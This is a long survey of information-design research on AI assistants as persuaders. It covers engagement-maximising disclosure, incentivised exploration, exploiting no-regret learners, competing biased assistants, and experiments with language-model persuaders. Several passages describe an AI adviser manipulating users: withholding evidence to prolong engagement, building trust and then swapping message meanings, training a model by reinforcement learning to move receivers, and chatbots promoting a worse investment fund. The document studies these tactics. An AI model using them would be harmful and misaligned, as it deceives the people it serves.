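| Cost of the time | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Net gain | 0.24 | 0 |

The platform's decisive message has about a 4 percent chance of arriving in any given minute. It is worth 0.85 to the person, so a minute of reading is worth 0.033 on average, exactly the value of the time they give up. If the message does not arrive, the person has learned nothing and their belief is still 0.5, so they face the same choice the next minute. At every point, they expect to do equally well whether they stay or leave.

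The platform keeps the person uncertain because partial evidence would move their belief towards an answer until further reading was no longer worth the effort, and they would leave. Hébert and Zhong prove that when there are two states and evidence can change beliefs only gradually, the platform can do no better than use the policy that is best for the person. The person would then leave once their belief reached 0.73.

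The platform can do this without committing to a policy in advance. Suppose the person's belief starts at 0.3. If a message moved it to 0.5, they would have more to gain from further evidence, and a platform free to change its policy would slow down and take that gain for itself. The person would foresee this. A policy that the platform has no incentive to abandon can therefore keep the person at 0.3, or move them to 0.7, where they are just as uncertain, until the decisive message arrives.

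What the person learns depends on how the platform measures engagement. If every kind of engagement counts equally, and effort is measured by entropy, as it is for inattentive readers, the platform sends only evidence relevant to the person's decision. Irrelevant material would take just as long to process without giving the person a reason to stay. Hébert and Zhong compare the result to the "rabbit holes" of recommendation algorithms, since the person ends up with more extreme beliefs than they would have chosen.

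A platform may instead earn money only from irrelevant content, such as sponsored posts that look like all the others. It then supplies exactly the useful evidence the person would have chosen, and adds enough irrelevant content to cancel the benefit. In the example, the person spends 7 minutes on useful evidence and 7 on irrelevant content, chooses correctly 73 times in 100, and again gains nothing overall. So the quality of people's decisions is a poor measure of how well an assistant serves them, because it ranks the platform that keeps people for 25 minutes above one that follows their own best policy.

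The loss is larger when the person could take in the whole answer at once, as they often could with a chatbot. An assistant that served them would give the answer immediately, for a gain of 1. One that maximised the time they spent with it would make them wait half an hour on average and then tell them everything, so although they would always choose correctly, the wait would leave them with no net gain.

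These results assume that the platform knows exactly what the person's time is worth. Someone who valued an hour at slightly more than 2 would leave at once, so a platform unsure of that value would probably have to let most people keep some benefit.

### Getting early users to try things

An assistant with many users has a different reason to withhold evidence. Anyone who tries an unfamiliar option produces information for later users but bears the risk alone. An option that looks worse on sparse early evidence may therefore remain untried even if it is the best (*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, 2019). *Incentivised exploration* is the recommender's problem of getting some people to try such options through communication alone. *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) derives the disclosure policy that maximises the total welfare of users who arrive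 one after another.

Suppose there are two statistics courses, and each is worth the same to everyone who takes it. The established course is equally likely to be worth 2, 6 or 10, and the new course is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. The first user takes the established course, because it is worth 6 on average and the new one only 5. If the recommender publishes the result, the second user tries the new course only if the established one turned out to be worth 2. If it was worth 6, nobody ever tries the new course, although it has an even chance of being worth 10.

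The recommender can do better by hiding the first result from the second user and recommending the new course whenever the established one was worth 2 or 6. On hearing this recommendation, the second user infers that the established course is worth 4 on average, so they prefer the new one. From the third user onwards, the recommender has enough information to send everybody to the better course.

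| Average value to | Results public | First result hidden from second user |
|---|---|---|
| First user | 6 | 6 |
| Second user | 7 | 6.67 |
| Each later user | 7.33 | 8 |

If the established course was worth 6, the second user loses by trying the new one, which is worth 5 on average. Averaged over all the possible values of the established course, they still get more than the 6 they would expect with no recommender. Each later user gains 0.67 on average, twice the second user's average loss, so hiding the result raises total welfare even if only one more person arrives.

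The recommender can experiment only as fast as people are willing to follow its recommendations. If the established course's middle value were 9 instead of 6, a second user who heard "try the new course" would estimate the established one at 5.5 and refuse. To keep that user willing, the recommender could recommend the new course in only three quarters of the cases where the established one was worth 9. It could use the third user for the remaining quarter, because that user would know the recommendation might also mean that somebody had already found the new course to be worth 10. According to the abstract of a talk about the paper on Microsoft's website, as the number of users grows, welfare approaches what a planner who could give orders would achieve.

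According to *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024), the method works because of information asymmetry: the recommender has seen more results than any one user. If a second user can read the first user's review and learns that the established course was worth 6, they will not agree to try the other one. Users must also work out what a bare recommendation implies. Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2018), in *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure*, make this easier by showing each user the actual choices and results of some earlier users. The system decides in advance whose results each person will see, so it cannot pick them for their content. Early users are in separate small groups, and some groups happen to have bad luck with the popular option and try the other one. Later users see the results of several groups together. In the long run, the total loss from experimenting grows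 at the slowest possible rate.

Hiding results is easier to justify for facts that many users share, such as how good a teacher is, than for one person's taste. *Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2019) allows users' preferences to differ, but people can learn less from each other's experiments when they have less in common. If the same person makes all the choices, they get both the worse results early on and the benefit later. A far-sighted person would then want to experiment anyway, and the assistant would have no need to hide anything from them.

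*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* says that a company's aims in exploration usually agree closely with social welfare. That may be true for users as a group, but exploration can give the second user worse advice in order to help later users, and the second user probably thought the advice was chosen for their own benefit.

### People who judge an assistant by its record

Few people compute posteriors. Someone who uses an assistant every day is more likely to act on their memory of how its advice turned out. In *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, Lin and Chen (2024) replace the Bayesian receiver with such a person. In each of T rounds, the assistant sees a new state and sends a message, and the person chooses an action using only their experience of earlier rounds. The person need not know the prior or the assistant's policy, and the assistant does not commit to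 a policy.

A person's *regret* is how much more they would have earned, in hindsight, with the best fixed rule that assigns one action to each message. Such a rule might include "always enrol after a favourable account". *Swap regret* makes the same comparison with rules that can also depend on the action the person took, such as "whenever you saw a favourable account and enrolled, skip instead", so it is harder to keep low. A learner is *no-regret*, or *no-swap-regret*, if the corresponding regret per round falls to zero as the number of rounds grows.

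Let U* be the most that the assistant could earn per round by committing to a policy and facing a correct reasoner. In the original course example, where the prior is 0.3, U* is 0.6. Lin and Chen prove that the assistant can earn at least

U* − O(√(Reg/T))

against any no-regret learner, and at most

U* + O(SReg/T)

against a no-swap-regret learner. Reg and SReg are upper limits on the learner's total regret and swap regret, and O(·) leaves out a constant that depends on the payoffs and the prior.

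The assistant can achieve the lower bound by using one well-chosen policy in every round, even if it doesn't know how the person learns. The person learns from experience how informative each message is, so repetition can replace commitment. In the course example, an assistant with no published rule can still approach 60 enrolments in 100, although nobody would believe the assistant in a single conversation.

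The upper bound holds even if the assistant knows the person's learning method and changes its policy every round. To prove this, Lin and Chen treat the assistant's message and the action the learning method selects as a single combined message. Low swap regret means the selected action is almost the best response to this combined message, so the assistant can do little better than in ordinary persuasion.

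The lower bound contains a square root because a learner's small mistakes can cause the assistant large losses. A person who loses only δ per round on average may be making mistakes of size √δ in a fraction √δ of rounds, and the assistant can lose a full enrolment each time. With standard learning methods, total regret grows in proportion to √T, where T is the number of rounds. The assistant's possible shortfall then halves each time the number of rounds grows sixteenfold, while its possible excess halves with each fourfold increase. These guarantees are of little use for someone who chooses a course once a year, but they matter more for daily reading recommendations.

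### Which learners an assistant can exploit

Many no-regret methods are *mean-based*, which means that when they receive a message, they almost always choose the action with the best total record for that message. Slides by Lin (2026), in *Non-Bayesian Information Design*, sketch how a sender might exploit such a learner by giving honest recommendations until the receiver trusts them, then recommending everything.

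In the course example, this trick does no better than the committed policy. Suppose the person faces the same decision 1,750 times, with a new short course each time, and gains 1 from a suitable course and loses 1 from an unsuitable one. The assistant is honest for the first 1,000 rounds, and the person enrols 300 times and gains 300. For the next 750 rounds, the assistant calls every course suitable. The person enrols in all of them, but only 225 are suitable and 525 are not, so they lose the 300 they had gained and stop enrolling. Over the 1,750 rounds, they have enrolled in 60 percent of the courses and chosen correctly 70 percent of the time, just as under the committed policy.

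No other trick would do better. A no-regret learner does almost as well as they would by always skipping, which is right 70 percent of the time. Their unsuitable enrolments can therefore only slightly outnumber their suitable ones, and at most 30 courses in 100 are suitable.

With three actions, the person can lose much more. In an adaptation of Lin and Chen's example, a weekly lecture is equally likely to be revision or new material, and the person can skim it, study it or buy a summary.

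| Person's payoff | Revision | New material |
|---|---|---|
| Skim | just above 0 | −1 |
| Study | −1 | 1 |
| Buy the summary | 0 | 0 |

The assistant earns 2 when the person buys a summary of new material, loses 2 when they buy a summary of revision, and gets nothing otherwise. No policy the assistant commits to earns it more than 0 on average, because a person who reasons correctly will study instead if they think new material is more likely than revision.

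For the first half of the rounds, the assistant says "blue" for revision and "green" for new material. A mean-based learner learns to skim after "blue" and study after "green". The assistant then swaps the two messages. After "blue", which now means new material, skimming soon loses its small lead over buying the summary. Studying after "blue" still has a bad record from the first half, so the person buys the summary nearly every time. After "green", which now means revision, studying has such a good record that the person keeps doing it almost to the end.

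The assistant earns about 1/2 per round over the whole period. The person gains in the first half and loses nearly all of it in the second. Someone who noticed the swap could have averaged about 1/2 per round throughout. The person's ordinary regret is close to zero, because no fixed rule for responding to "blue" and "green" would have done much better over both halves. Their swap regret is large, because they would have earned 1 by studying almost every time they bought the summary.

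An assistant can exploit a person who relies on what has worked overall. A person who also checks whether each of their habits still works, as a no-swap-regret learner does, is much safer, but may still be exploitable if they know something the assistant doesn't. Lin's slides cite auctions in which a seller can exploit a no-swap-regret buyer who has private information.

### When the assistant does not know the person

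Real assistants rarely know exactly what a person wants or what else they have read. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) models a sender whose receivers also consult an outside source, such as a review site. The sender cannot see this source and does not know how reliable it is. In each round, the sender commits to a policy, then observes the state and which of two actions the receiver takes.

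In the earlier example, the friend's opinion of the course is right 80 percent of the time. The assistant can send messages that would, on their own, justify different beliefs, and observe how often people enrol.

| Belief the message alone would justify | Enrol, if the course suits | Enrol, if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 80% | 20% |
| Above 0.8 | 100% | 100% |

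The assistant can infer how reliable the friend is from the jumps at 0.2 and 0.8, although it never hears what the friend said. Its best policy is then to send a message worth 0.8 one time in six and a message worth 0.2 otherwise, and 43 people in 100 enrol. If it could hear the friend's opinion each time, 50 would enrol. In both cases people choose correctly 80 times in 100, the same as with the friend's advice alone.

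The number of response patterns can grow exponentially with the number of states. Vurankaya and Topcu avoid learning each one separately by searching for the jumps along a single line of beliefs. The sender's regret, measured against a sender that knew the outside source from the start, grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, so the average loss per round halves with every sixteenfold increase in rounds. The method works only if the outside source stays the same and the sender already knows the receivers' payoffs, and computing the final policy can take exponential time. It is still unknown whether regret can grow more slowly and what happens with more than two actions.

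An assistant can also learn from people who reject its advice. In *Deviation-Based Learning* (2021), a recommender learns what expert users know by observing how they act after its recommendations. Simply naming a choice is often an inefficient way to learn this, probably because people who follow the recommendation reveal little about what they would otherwise have done.

Uncertainty about what the person wants could be more serious, since the persuasive policy relies on the person being exactly indifferent. In *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026) study a sender that knows the receiver's payoffs only to within a small margin. They find that, for almost all receiver payoffs, the sender comes close to the usual result whether it maximises its worst-case payoff or minimises its largest possible regret.

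A person can benefit when the assistant is unsure what it takes to persuade them. In the course example, suppose the assistant knows only that the person's threshold for enrolling is a belief between 0.49 and 0.51. It can design its favourable message to raise their belief to 0.51, and 59 people in 100 enrol instead of 60. If the range is 0.4 to 0.6, an assistant that prepares for the worst aims for 0.6, and 50 enrol. If the person's true threshold is 0.5, they now choose correctly 80 times in 100 instead of 70.

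The exceptions are cases where every optimal policy depends on the receiver taking an action that is best for them only when it exactly ties with another. In Gradwohl and colleagues' example, a job candidate has an even chance of being qualified and chooses who will write references. Rejection is worth 0 to the candidate, a short contract 0.1 and a long contract 1. If the recruiter is indifferent between the two contracts when a candidate is certainly qualified, the candidate can get 0.5 on average in the model. If the recruiter prefers the short contract even slightly, the long one is never the best choice, and the candidate gets less than 0.1.

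Such ties can arise naturally when one option is a compromise between two others. Suppose the person can also take half the course, for a payoff midway between those of enrolling and skipping. Half the course is as good as the alternatives only at a belief of exactly 0.5. An assistant that earns a commission only on half-courses would expect to sell them to 60 people in 100, but would sell none if people found half a course even slightly less attractive.

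## Competition between several assistants

The person could also ask a second assistant, built by somebody with different aims. Suppose the seller of the statistics course built the first assistant to increase enrolment, and a streaming service built the second to keep the person's evenings free. If the person asked only the first, it would use its persuasive policy. If they asked only the second, it would say nothing, because the person skips the course by default. Either way, the person would choose correctly 70 times in 100. If they hear both, and each assistant knows about the other, this can rise to 100.

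### Adding to what a rival reveals

In Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, several senders choose their policies at the same time. Each can add to what the others reveal but cannot take anything away. In equilibrium, no sender gains by changing its own policy alone, so no sender wants to add evidence at any belief the policies produce.

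People who see the first assistant's favourable account believe with probability 0.5 that the course suits them, and they enrol. The second assistant could give these people a little more evidence, so that 98 percent of them end at 0.49 and skip the course, while the other 2 percent become certain that it suits them. The first assistant would then want to give the people at 0.49 more evidence, so that most return to 0.5 and enrol, while the rest drop to 0. One of the assistants always has a reason to add evidence until every belief is 0 or 1, so people learn whether the course suits them. Gentzkow and Kamenica get the same result when a defence attorney joins the prosecutor in their earlier example.

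A second assistant with the same aim as the first would not have this effect. If both aim for enrolment, the persuasive policy is still an equilibrium. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, because neither assistant can undo what the other reveals, but both do better under the persuasive policy.

Rivals whose interests partly overlap may leave some doubt. In a variant of the trial, the judge must decide whether the CIA obtained a confession legally, and both attorneys also want to keep terrorists from learning the agency's methods. If the attorneys give this shared concern a weight of 16 in Gentzkow and Kamenica's formula, the judge's belief must end at 0.25 or below, or at 0.75 or above. She then decides correctly 75 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the equilibrium.

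### What each sender can report on

These results assume that any sender can run any experiment for free, including one whose results depend on what a rival's experiment shows. They also assume that the receiver can process everything, so no sender can bury a rival's evidence under useless messages. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives the exact condition under which competing senders never reveal less than colluding ones, whatever their preferences. The senders' options must be *Blackwell-connected*, which means that whatever the others reveal, each sender can by itself bring about any more informative outcome that the group could produce. The result covers only senders that do not randomise over policies, because a sender that cannot predict its rivals' policies does not know what to add.

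The condition fails if each company can report only on its own product. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's example, each of two drugs has a 20 percent chance of being highly effective for a given consumer. Half of consumers always buy the more promising drug. The other half buy it only if its chance of being highly effective is above one half. Each company either reveals whether its own drug is highly effective for each consumer or reveals nothing. The table shows the percentage of consumers who buy from company 1 and company 2, respectively.

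| | Company 2 silent | Company 2 discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 silent | 25, 25 | 40, 20 |
| Company 1 discloses | 20, 40 | 34, 34 |

Each company sells more by staying silent, whatever the other does, so consumers learn nothing. If the companies colluded, they would both disclose and sell to 68 percent of consumers instead of 50. If each could also report on the other's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium. Assistants that have data only on their own maker's courses could end up in the same position as these companies.

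Adding senders can help the receiver. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (Au and Kawai, 2020) finds that when each sender discloses the quality of its own proposal, senders disclose more as their number grows, approaching full disclosure. But *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* identifies communication games in which extra senders can harm the receiver. Senders can also reveal a trivial fact and withhold an important one. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, the senders want to reveal the important fact only if the trivial one stays hidden. If each expects the other to reveal the trivial fact, neither has a reason to reveal the important one.

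### Biases that cancel

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give a condition on what the assistants want. Let u(a, ω) be the person's payoff and Uᵢ(a, ω) the payoff of assistant i. The condition requires weights wᵢ that are never negative and add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, ω) + c − u(a, ω)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. In other words, some weighted average of the assistants' payoffs matches the person's, up to a constant and an error of at most ε. The set of all such averages is the *convex hull* of the assistants' payoff functions. No single assistant has to want what the person wants, and the person does not have to know the weights.

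In their example, a doctor consults medical assistants, each of which favours good outcomes for patients but also one manufacturer's drugs. Suppose there are two drugs, A and B, and the doctor gets a payoff of 1 for prescribing the one that suits the patient and 0 for the other. Each assistant gets the doctor's payoff plus a bonus of 2 whenever she prescribes its maker's drug.

| Prescription | Assistant A | Assistant B | Average of the two | Doctor |
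|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A, which suits | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Drug A, which does not | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Drug B, which suits | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Drug B, which does not | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Each assistant would prefer the doctor to prescribe its drug to everyone. But whichever drug the doctor prescribes, one of them gets the bonus, so the assistants' average payoff is always the doctor's payoff plus 1. The condition therefore holds exactly, with equal weights, c = −1 and ε = 0.

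### Three ways to use the assistants

Collina and colleagues prove a guarantee for each of three ways a person might use such assistants. They assume in all three cases that the assistants commit to their policies and reach an equilibrium.

The guarantee that needs the fewest assumptions applies to a person who tests all the assistants and then uses only the one that serves them best. In every equilibrium, this person does at most 2ε worse than they would with a perfectly aligned assistant.

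To see why, suppose that each drug in the drug example suits half of patients. Under full disclosure, each assistant gets 3 for half of patients and 1 for the other half, an average of 2. Suppose instead that the doctor's chosen assistant sometimes leads her to the wrong drug. The two assistants' payoffs add up to 4 for a right prescription but only 2 for a wrong one, so at least one assistant averages less than 2. That assistant would gain by switching to full disclosure, because the doctor would then choose it. So no policy that leads to mistakes can be part of an equilibrium. The general proof compares weighted sums in the same way, with the error ε appearing once on each side.

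The argument requires an assistant to care about the doctor's choices even when she is using a rival assistant. This is plausible for a drug company, which profits from a prescription no matter who recommended it.

A person who consults all the assistants before each decision gets the same guarantee if a perfectly aligned assistant could teach them their best action. Any assistant that switched to the aligned policy would then lead them to that action. This person must also know every assistant's policy and combine the messages correctly.

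The remaining guarantee allows for people who make mistakes. In each round of conversation, the person truthfully reports how good they expect each action to be. They then choose by *quantal response*, the same rule as the Boltzmann rationality described earlier. An aligned assistant now has to teach them only roughly how good each action is. Small differences in what the person learns change their choices only slightly, so it still matters little which assistant teaches them. The assistant can teach them well enough if, for example, the person's information and the assistants' are substitutes, meaning that each is less useful to someone who has the other.

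This last guarantee is weak in practice. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the formula requires more than 100 trillion rounds of conversation to keep one of its error terms below 0.1. That is a worst-case figure, and real conversations may need far fewer.

Having biased assistants on both sides is not enough to help a person if the assistants ignore each other. In another of Collina and colleagues' examples, a defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the payoffs of a prosecutor and a defence attorney add up exactly to the judge's. If each lawyer plans as if the other did not exist, the prosecutor says nothing, because the judge would convict by default. The defence attorney labels all the innocent defendants and half the guilty ones as innocent. The judge is then right two-thirds of the time, the same as she would be with no lawyers.

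### How close language models come

Collina and colleagues also tested whether combinations of language models match a person's preferences better than any single model does. In their first experiment, GPT-4.1 mini simulated the person, scoring 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset with a prompt to judge by common sense. Each assistant was the same model with a different rewording of that prompt, and there were up to 100 assistants. With all 100, the best weighted combination had a mean squared error about 52 percent lower than the best single assistant's.

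A repeat of the test used MovieLens, a set of film ratings, and took the average human rating of each film as the person's preferences. The best weighted combination of the assistants reduced the squared error by about 71 percent, or 75 percent if the weights did not have to add up to 1. The choice of weights mattered, since a simple average of all the assistants did worse than the best single assistant.

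OpinionQA contains answers to American opinion surveys from human respondents and nine language models, which allows a test on individual people. For samples of 50 respondents per survey, the best non-negative combination of models was consistently closer to a respondent's answers than the best single model was.

These results support the idea that a mixture can fit better than its parts, but they don't show that ε is small. A 52 percent fall in squared error corresponds to a fall of only about 30 percent in the typical error. The theorems also need a close match for every action in every state, but the experiments measured average error. A mixture could fit well on average and still be far off on the few choices where companies most want to steer people. Most of the assistants differed only in the wording of their prompts, although Collina and colleagues got similar results with assistants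 that played utilitarians, legal analysts or fans of particular film genres.

They also computed equilibria for small games in which the person tests up to six assistants and keeps the best. The person's payoff in the worst equilibrium was never below the guarantee. It sometimes equaled the guarantee but was usually higher, and in most cases adding a second assistant gave a significant improvement.

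### Biases that every assistant shares

Competition can't cancel a bias that all the assistants share. If every assistant earns more the longer people stay, every weighted average of their payoffs also favours long conversations. Similarly, when the two assistants both want the person to enrol in the same course, neither gains by offering a better policy, so someone who tests both and keeps the better one still chooses correctly only 70 times in 100.

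Random errors are easier to deal with. Suppose each developer tries to give its assistant the person's payoff function and gets it right on average, with independent errors. If there are two actions and two states, 254 assistants are enough, by Collina and colleagues' formula, for a simple average of their payoff functions to be within 0.1 of the person's payoff for every combination of action and state, with 95 percent probability. Real developers use similar data and methods, so their errors are probably not independent, and adding more assistants would then help less.

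The condition can also fail when competition still leads to full disclosure. Suppose some patients need neither drug and the doctor can prescribe nothing. Both assistants prefer a prescription to none, and no weights reduce the error ε below 0.5, so the guarantee is empty. But if the doctor is unsure what the patient needs, she will prescribe at most one of the drugs, and the other drug's assistant would do better if she knew the truth. With Gentzkow and Kamenica's unrestricted experiments, that assistant can reveal it, so full disclosure is again the only equilibrium.

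### Equilibria that are hard to find

A guarantee about equilibria is useful only if companies get close to an equilibrium. A single assistant can find its best policy by solving a linear program. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves that with even one rival, whose policy is fixed and known, finding the best policy is NP-hard, and so is approximating it closely. In the paper's model, senders choose their messages independently once they know the state. Each message from the rival leaves the receiver with a different belief, so the sender has to choose one policy for a receiver who could hold any of those beliefs.

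Finding an equilibrium is also PPAD-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game, for which nobody knows a fast general method. This holds even with only two senders, two states and four actions, if the senders have many possible messages and the receiver is sometimes indifferent between actions even when she knows the state.

If the receiver has a single best action in each state, it is easy to construct an equilibrium that reveals it, even when each sender has few messages. For example, ten senders, each choosing between two messages, can identify the best of 512 actions so that any nine of the senders are enough, and no sender can change the outcome alone.

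However, the senders may prefer an outcome other than full revelation. Hossain and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate the senders' payoffs in randomly generated games, then used them to search for *local* equilibria, in which no sender gains from a small change of policy. The equilibria they found typically gave every sender a higher payoff than full revelation did. The existence of a fully revealing equilibrium is therefore weak evidence that companies would reveal everything. Collina and colleagues' guarantees are more useful because they cover every equilibrium.

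A person who tests the assistants and keeps the best one may benefit before the companies reach an equilibrium. An assistant they have not chosen can gain only by offering a better policy than their current one, so each successful challenge improves the advice they get. But the person has to measure how well each assistant serves them, and would probably need outside testers for that.

### An adviser that expects a second opinion

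People who do not know the assistants' policies can lose much of the benefit of a second opinion. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) studies an adviser who knows that people may also ask a personal AI. The adviser can predict the AI's answer, for example by asking it the same question, but does not know whether a given person has consulted it. A person who consults both treats the two recommendations as honest estimates and averages them, giving more weight to the source they trust more.

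Suppose a college wants a person to study 8 hours a week, while their personal AI recommends 5. The person has no view of their own and trusts both equally. If they ask only the college, they do what it recommends. If they ask both, they average the two recommendations. The college chooses the recommendation that brings the person's decision as close as possible to 8 hours, measured by squared error.

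| Share who ask the AI | College recommends | Hours without the AI | Hours with the AI | Average error if 8 is right | Average error if 5 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | – | 0 | 9 |
| 1/3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 0.67 | 8.33 |
| 2/3 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 11 | – | 8 | 0 | 9 |

The more people ask the AI, the more the college exaggerates. When everybody asks, the exaggeration completely cancels the AI's influence. The college does worst when two thirds of people ask, because it has to make a single recommendation for both those who ask and those who don't. Its loss also generally grows with the weight people give the AI. Its exaggeration grows with that weight at first, then shrinks. It shrinks because exaggerating no longer has much effect on people who ask the AI but still misleads those who don't.

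If 5 hours is right, the AI helps much less when the college reacts by exaggerating. When two thirds of people ask the AI, the average squared error falls from 9 to 4.5 if the college keeps recommending 8 hours, but only to 8 if it exaggerates. People who ask only the college are worse off because they study 9 hours instead of 8. If 8 hours is right, the exaggeration helps people overall, reducing the average squared error from 1.5 to 1, but those who ask only the college study an hour too much.

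## Experiments with language models as advisers

The theory assumes that the assistant can work out which evidence will move the person, and that the person can work out how far to trust it. Experiments with language models can test both assumptions. So far, models have persuaded people well without choosing their evidence very carefully, and people have made less allowance for an adviser's motives than the theory predicts.

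### Models that argue for a claim

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, based a test on Kamenica and Gentzkow's framework. A language model acts as the sender and argues for a claim from one of four debate datasets. Another model acts as the receiver and scores its position from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The persuasion gain is the change in this score. The table gives average gains over 475 cases with the same small receiver, Llama-3.1-8B.

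| Sender | One message | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, after training | 0.03 | 0.38 |

Reinforcement learning rewarded the small model for moving the receiver, and most of the improvement carried over to receivers it had not trained against. The receiver mattered more than the sender. Even before training, the small model moved a different receiver, Mistral-7B, by 1.21 points with one message, about five times as far as DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B.

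These results compare the models with one another, not with the theoretical optimum. We can estimate a rough limit on the sender's gain by assuming that the receiver picks whichever of the seven positions is nearest to the one it expects to be right. If the receiver updates its beliefs correctly, its expectation stays the same on average, so the sender can gain only from rounding, by at most one point on average. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded this limit, gaining 1.27 points over three rounds. The receiver may have had different payoffs from those assumed here, but it more likely gave one-sided arguments too much weight.

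In the benchmark from *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), the sender knows the state before it writes and has made no prior commitment about what it will say. The paper argues that language models are usually in this position, because they see the relevant facts first and cannot bind themselves to a policy that outsiders could verify. It therefore compares models with Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk theory. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), the model instead explains during the conversation how its evidence depends on the state, and the person has to decide whether to believe the explanation.

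### Choosing which facts to reveal

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, designed a game that a persuader can win only by revealing some of the facts and withholding others. Three policy proposals each affect three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the target to choose proposal A. The target knows five of them and on that basis prefers C. It would choose A if shown a particular two of the other four, but B if shown all four.

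The first target was a bot that believed every fact it was told and chose the proposal that best fit its assigned values. People then played the target. The persuaders were either people or o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Some persuaders could see what the target knew and valued, and others had to find out. The table shows the percentage of games the persuader won.

| Target | Persuader | Could see | Had to find out |
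|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | o3 | 65 | 6 |
| Bot | People | 22 | 29 |
| People | o3 | 66 | 51 |
| People | People | 35 | 34 |

Revealing facts at random wins less than 10 percent of games against the bot. When o3 could see the bot's values, it selected facts well, much as the sender in Bayesian persuasion would. But when it had to find out those values itself, it asked fewer questions than the human persuaders did and revealed twice as many facts, often including ones that helped B. A newer model might ask about the bot's values before revealing facts.

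Human targets were much easier to persuade than the bot, and the selection of facts explains little of the difference. In the games where o3 had to find out the target's values, it won 51 percent against people, but the same facts would have persuaded the bot in only 2 percent. The human targets were not careless, since they never did worse than the bot would have and did better in 19 percent of games. In another 20 percent, they chose differently from the bot but picked something that looked equally good, which may mean they gave way to the persuader in a tie, as Kamenica and Gentzkow assume. These figures come from the 184 games left after Moore and colleagues dropped 182 in which the target's initial choice did not fit the assigned values.

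### A chatbot with a fund to promote

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), 2,300 people acted as investors. Each decided how much of 100 units to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. The first fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9 percent of the final value, and the second charged 6 units and 3 percent. The first paid more to anyone who invested 66 units or fewer per period, and the second paid more to everyone else. This was true whatever the index did, so no attitude to risk could justify choosing the lower-paying fund.

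The adviser was either another participant or a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, and a random draw decided which fund the adviser would promote. In one version, investors learned that the chatbot came from their bank, and that a participant playing the bank would earn a bonus that depended on the investor's choice. The human advisers also earned a commission, and investors knew this. The table shows how many investors in 100 chose the right fund.

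| Adviser | Promotes the better fund | Promotes the worse fund | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64 |
| Chatbot, no stated interest | 87 | 34 | 61 |
| Chatbot from the bank | 90 | 35 | 63 |
| Ordinary participant | 80 | 49 | 64 |
| Financial adviser | 82 | 38 | 60 |

The chatbot was somewhat more persuasive when it promoted the better fund. On balance, it corrected about two thirds of the people who would have chosen wrongly and misled a little under half of those who would have chosen correctly. Skill protected people only to a limited extent. Among people who invested at least 67 units, 88 percent chose correctly without advice, but only 48 percent did when either chatbot promoted the worse fund.

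Because the draw was random, a recommendation on its own contained no information about which fund was better. A person who knew this would ignore it unless they could check the reasons, and would be right at least 64 percent of the time. Investors were right almost as often on average, but only because the draw favoured the better fund about half the time. If a bank always earned more from the worse fund, investors would choose correctly about 35 percent of the time.

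The theory assumes that people discount a bias they know about, but disclosing the bank's interest produced no measurable discount. The estimates are consistent with a discount of up to about 9 points when the chatbot promotes the worse fund, which is small beside the 29 points by which the neutral chatbot lowered right choices. However, the receiver in the persuasion model knows what the sender wants and the rule it follows, whereas these investors knew that the bank had an interest but not which fund it favoured, so they could not tell in which direction to correct. Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues that is closer to the model. In it, persuasive chatbots increased the choice of sponsored products, and explicitly disclosing the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect.

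### Learning from an adviser's mistakes

People who cannot work out an adviser's motives might still learn from its record. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with questions on physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. Each participant discussed four questions with GPT-4.5, which argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. On a fifth question, the model argued against the participant's first answer. Only some participants found out the correct answer after each conversation.

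| Participants, and their view on the fifth question | Correct answers shown? | Persuaded after four right answers | Persuaded after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 students, unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 128 students, unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| 106 students, sure and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 97 students, sure and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

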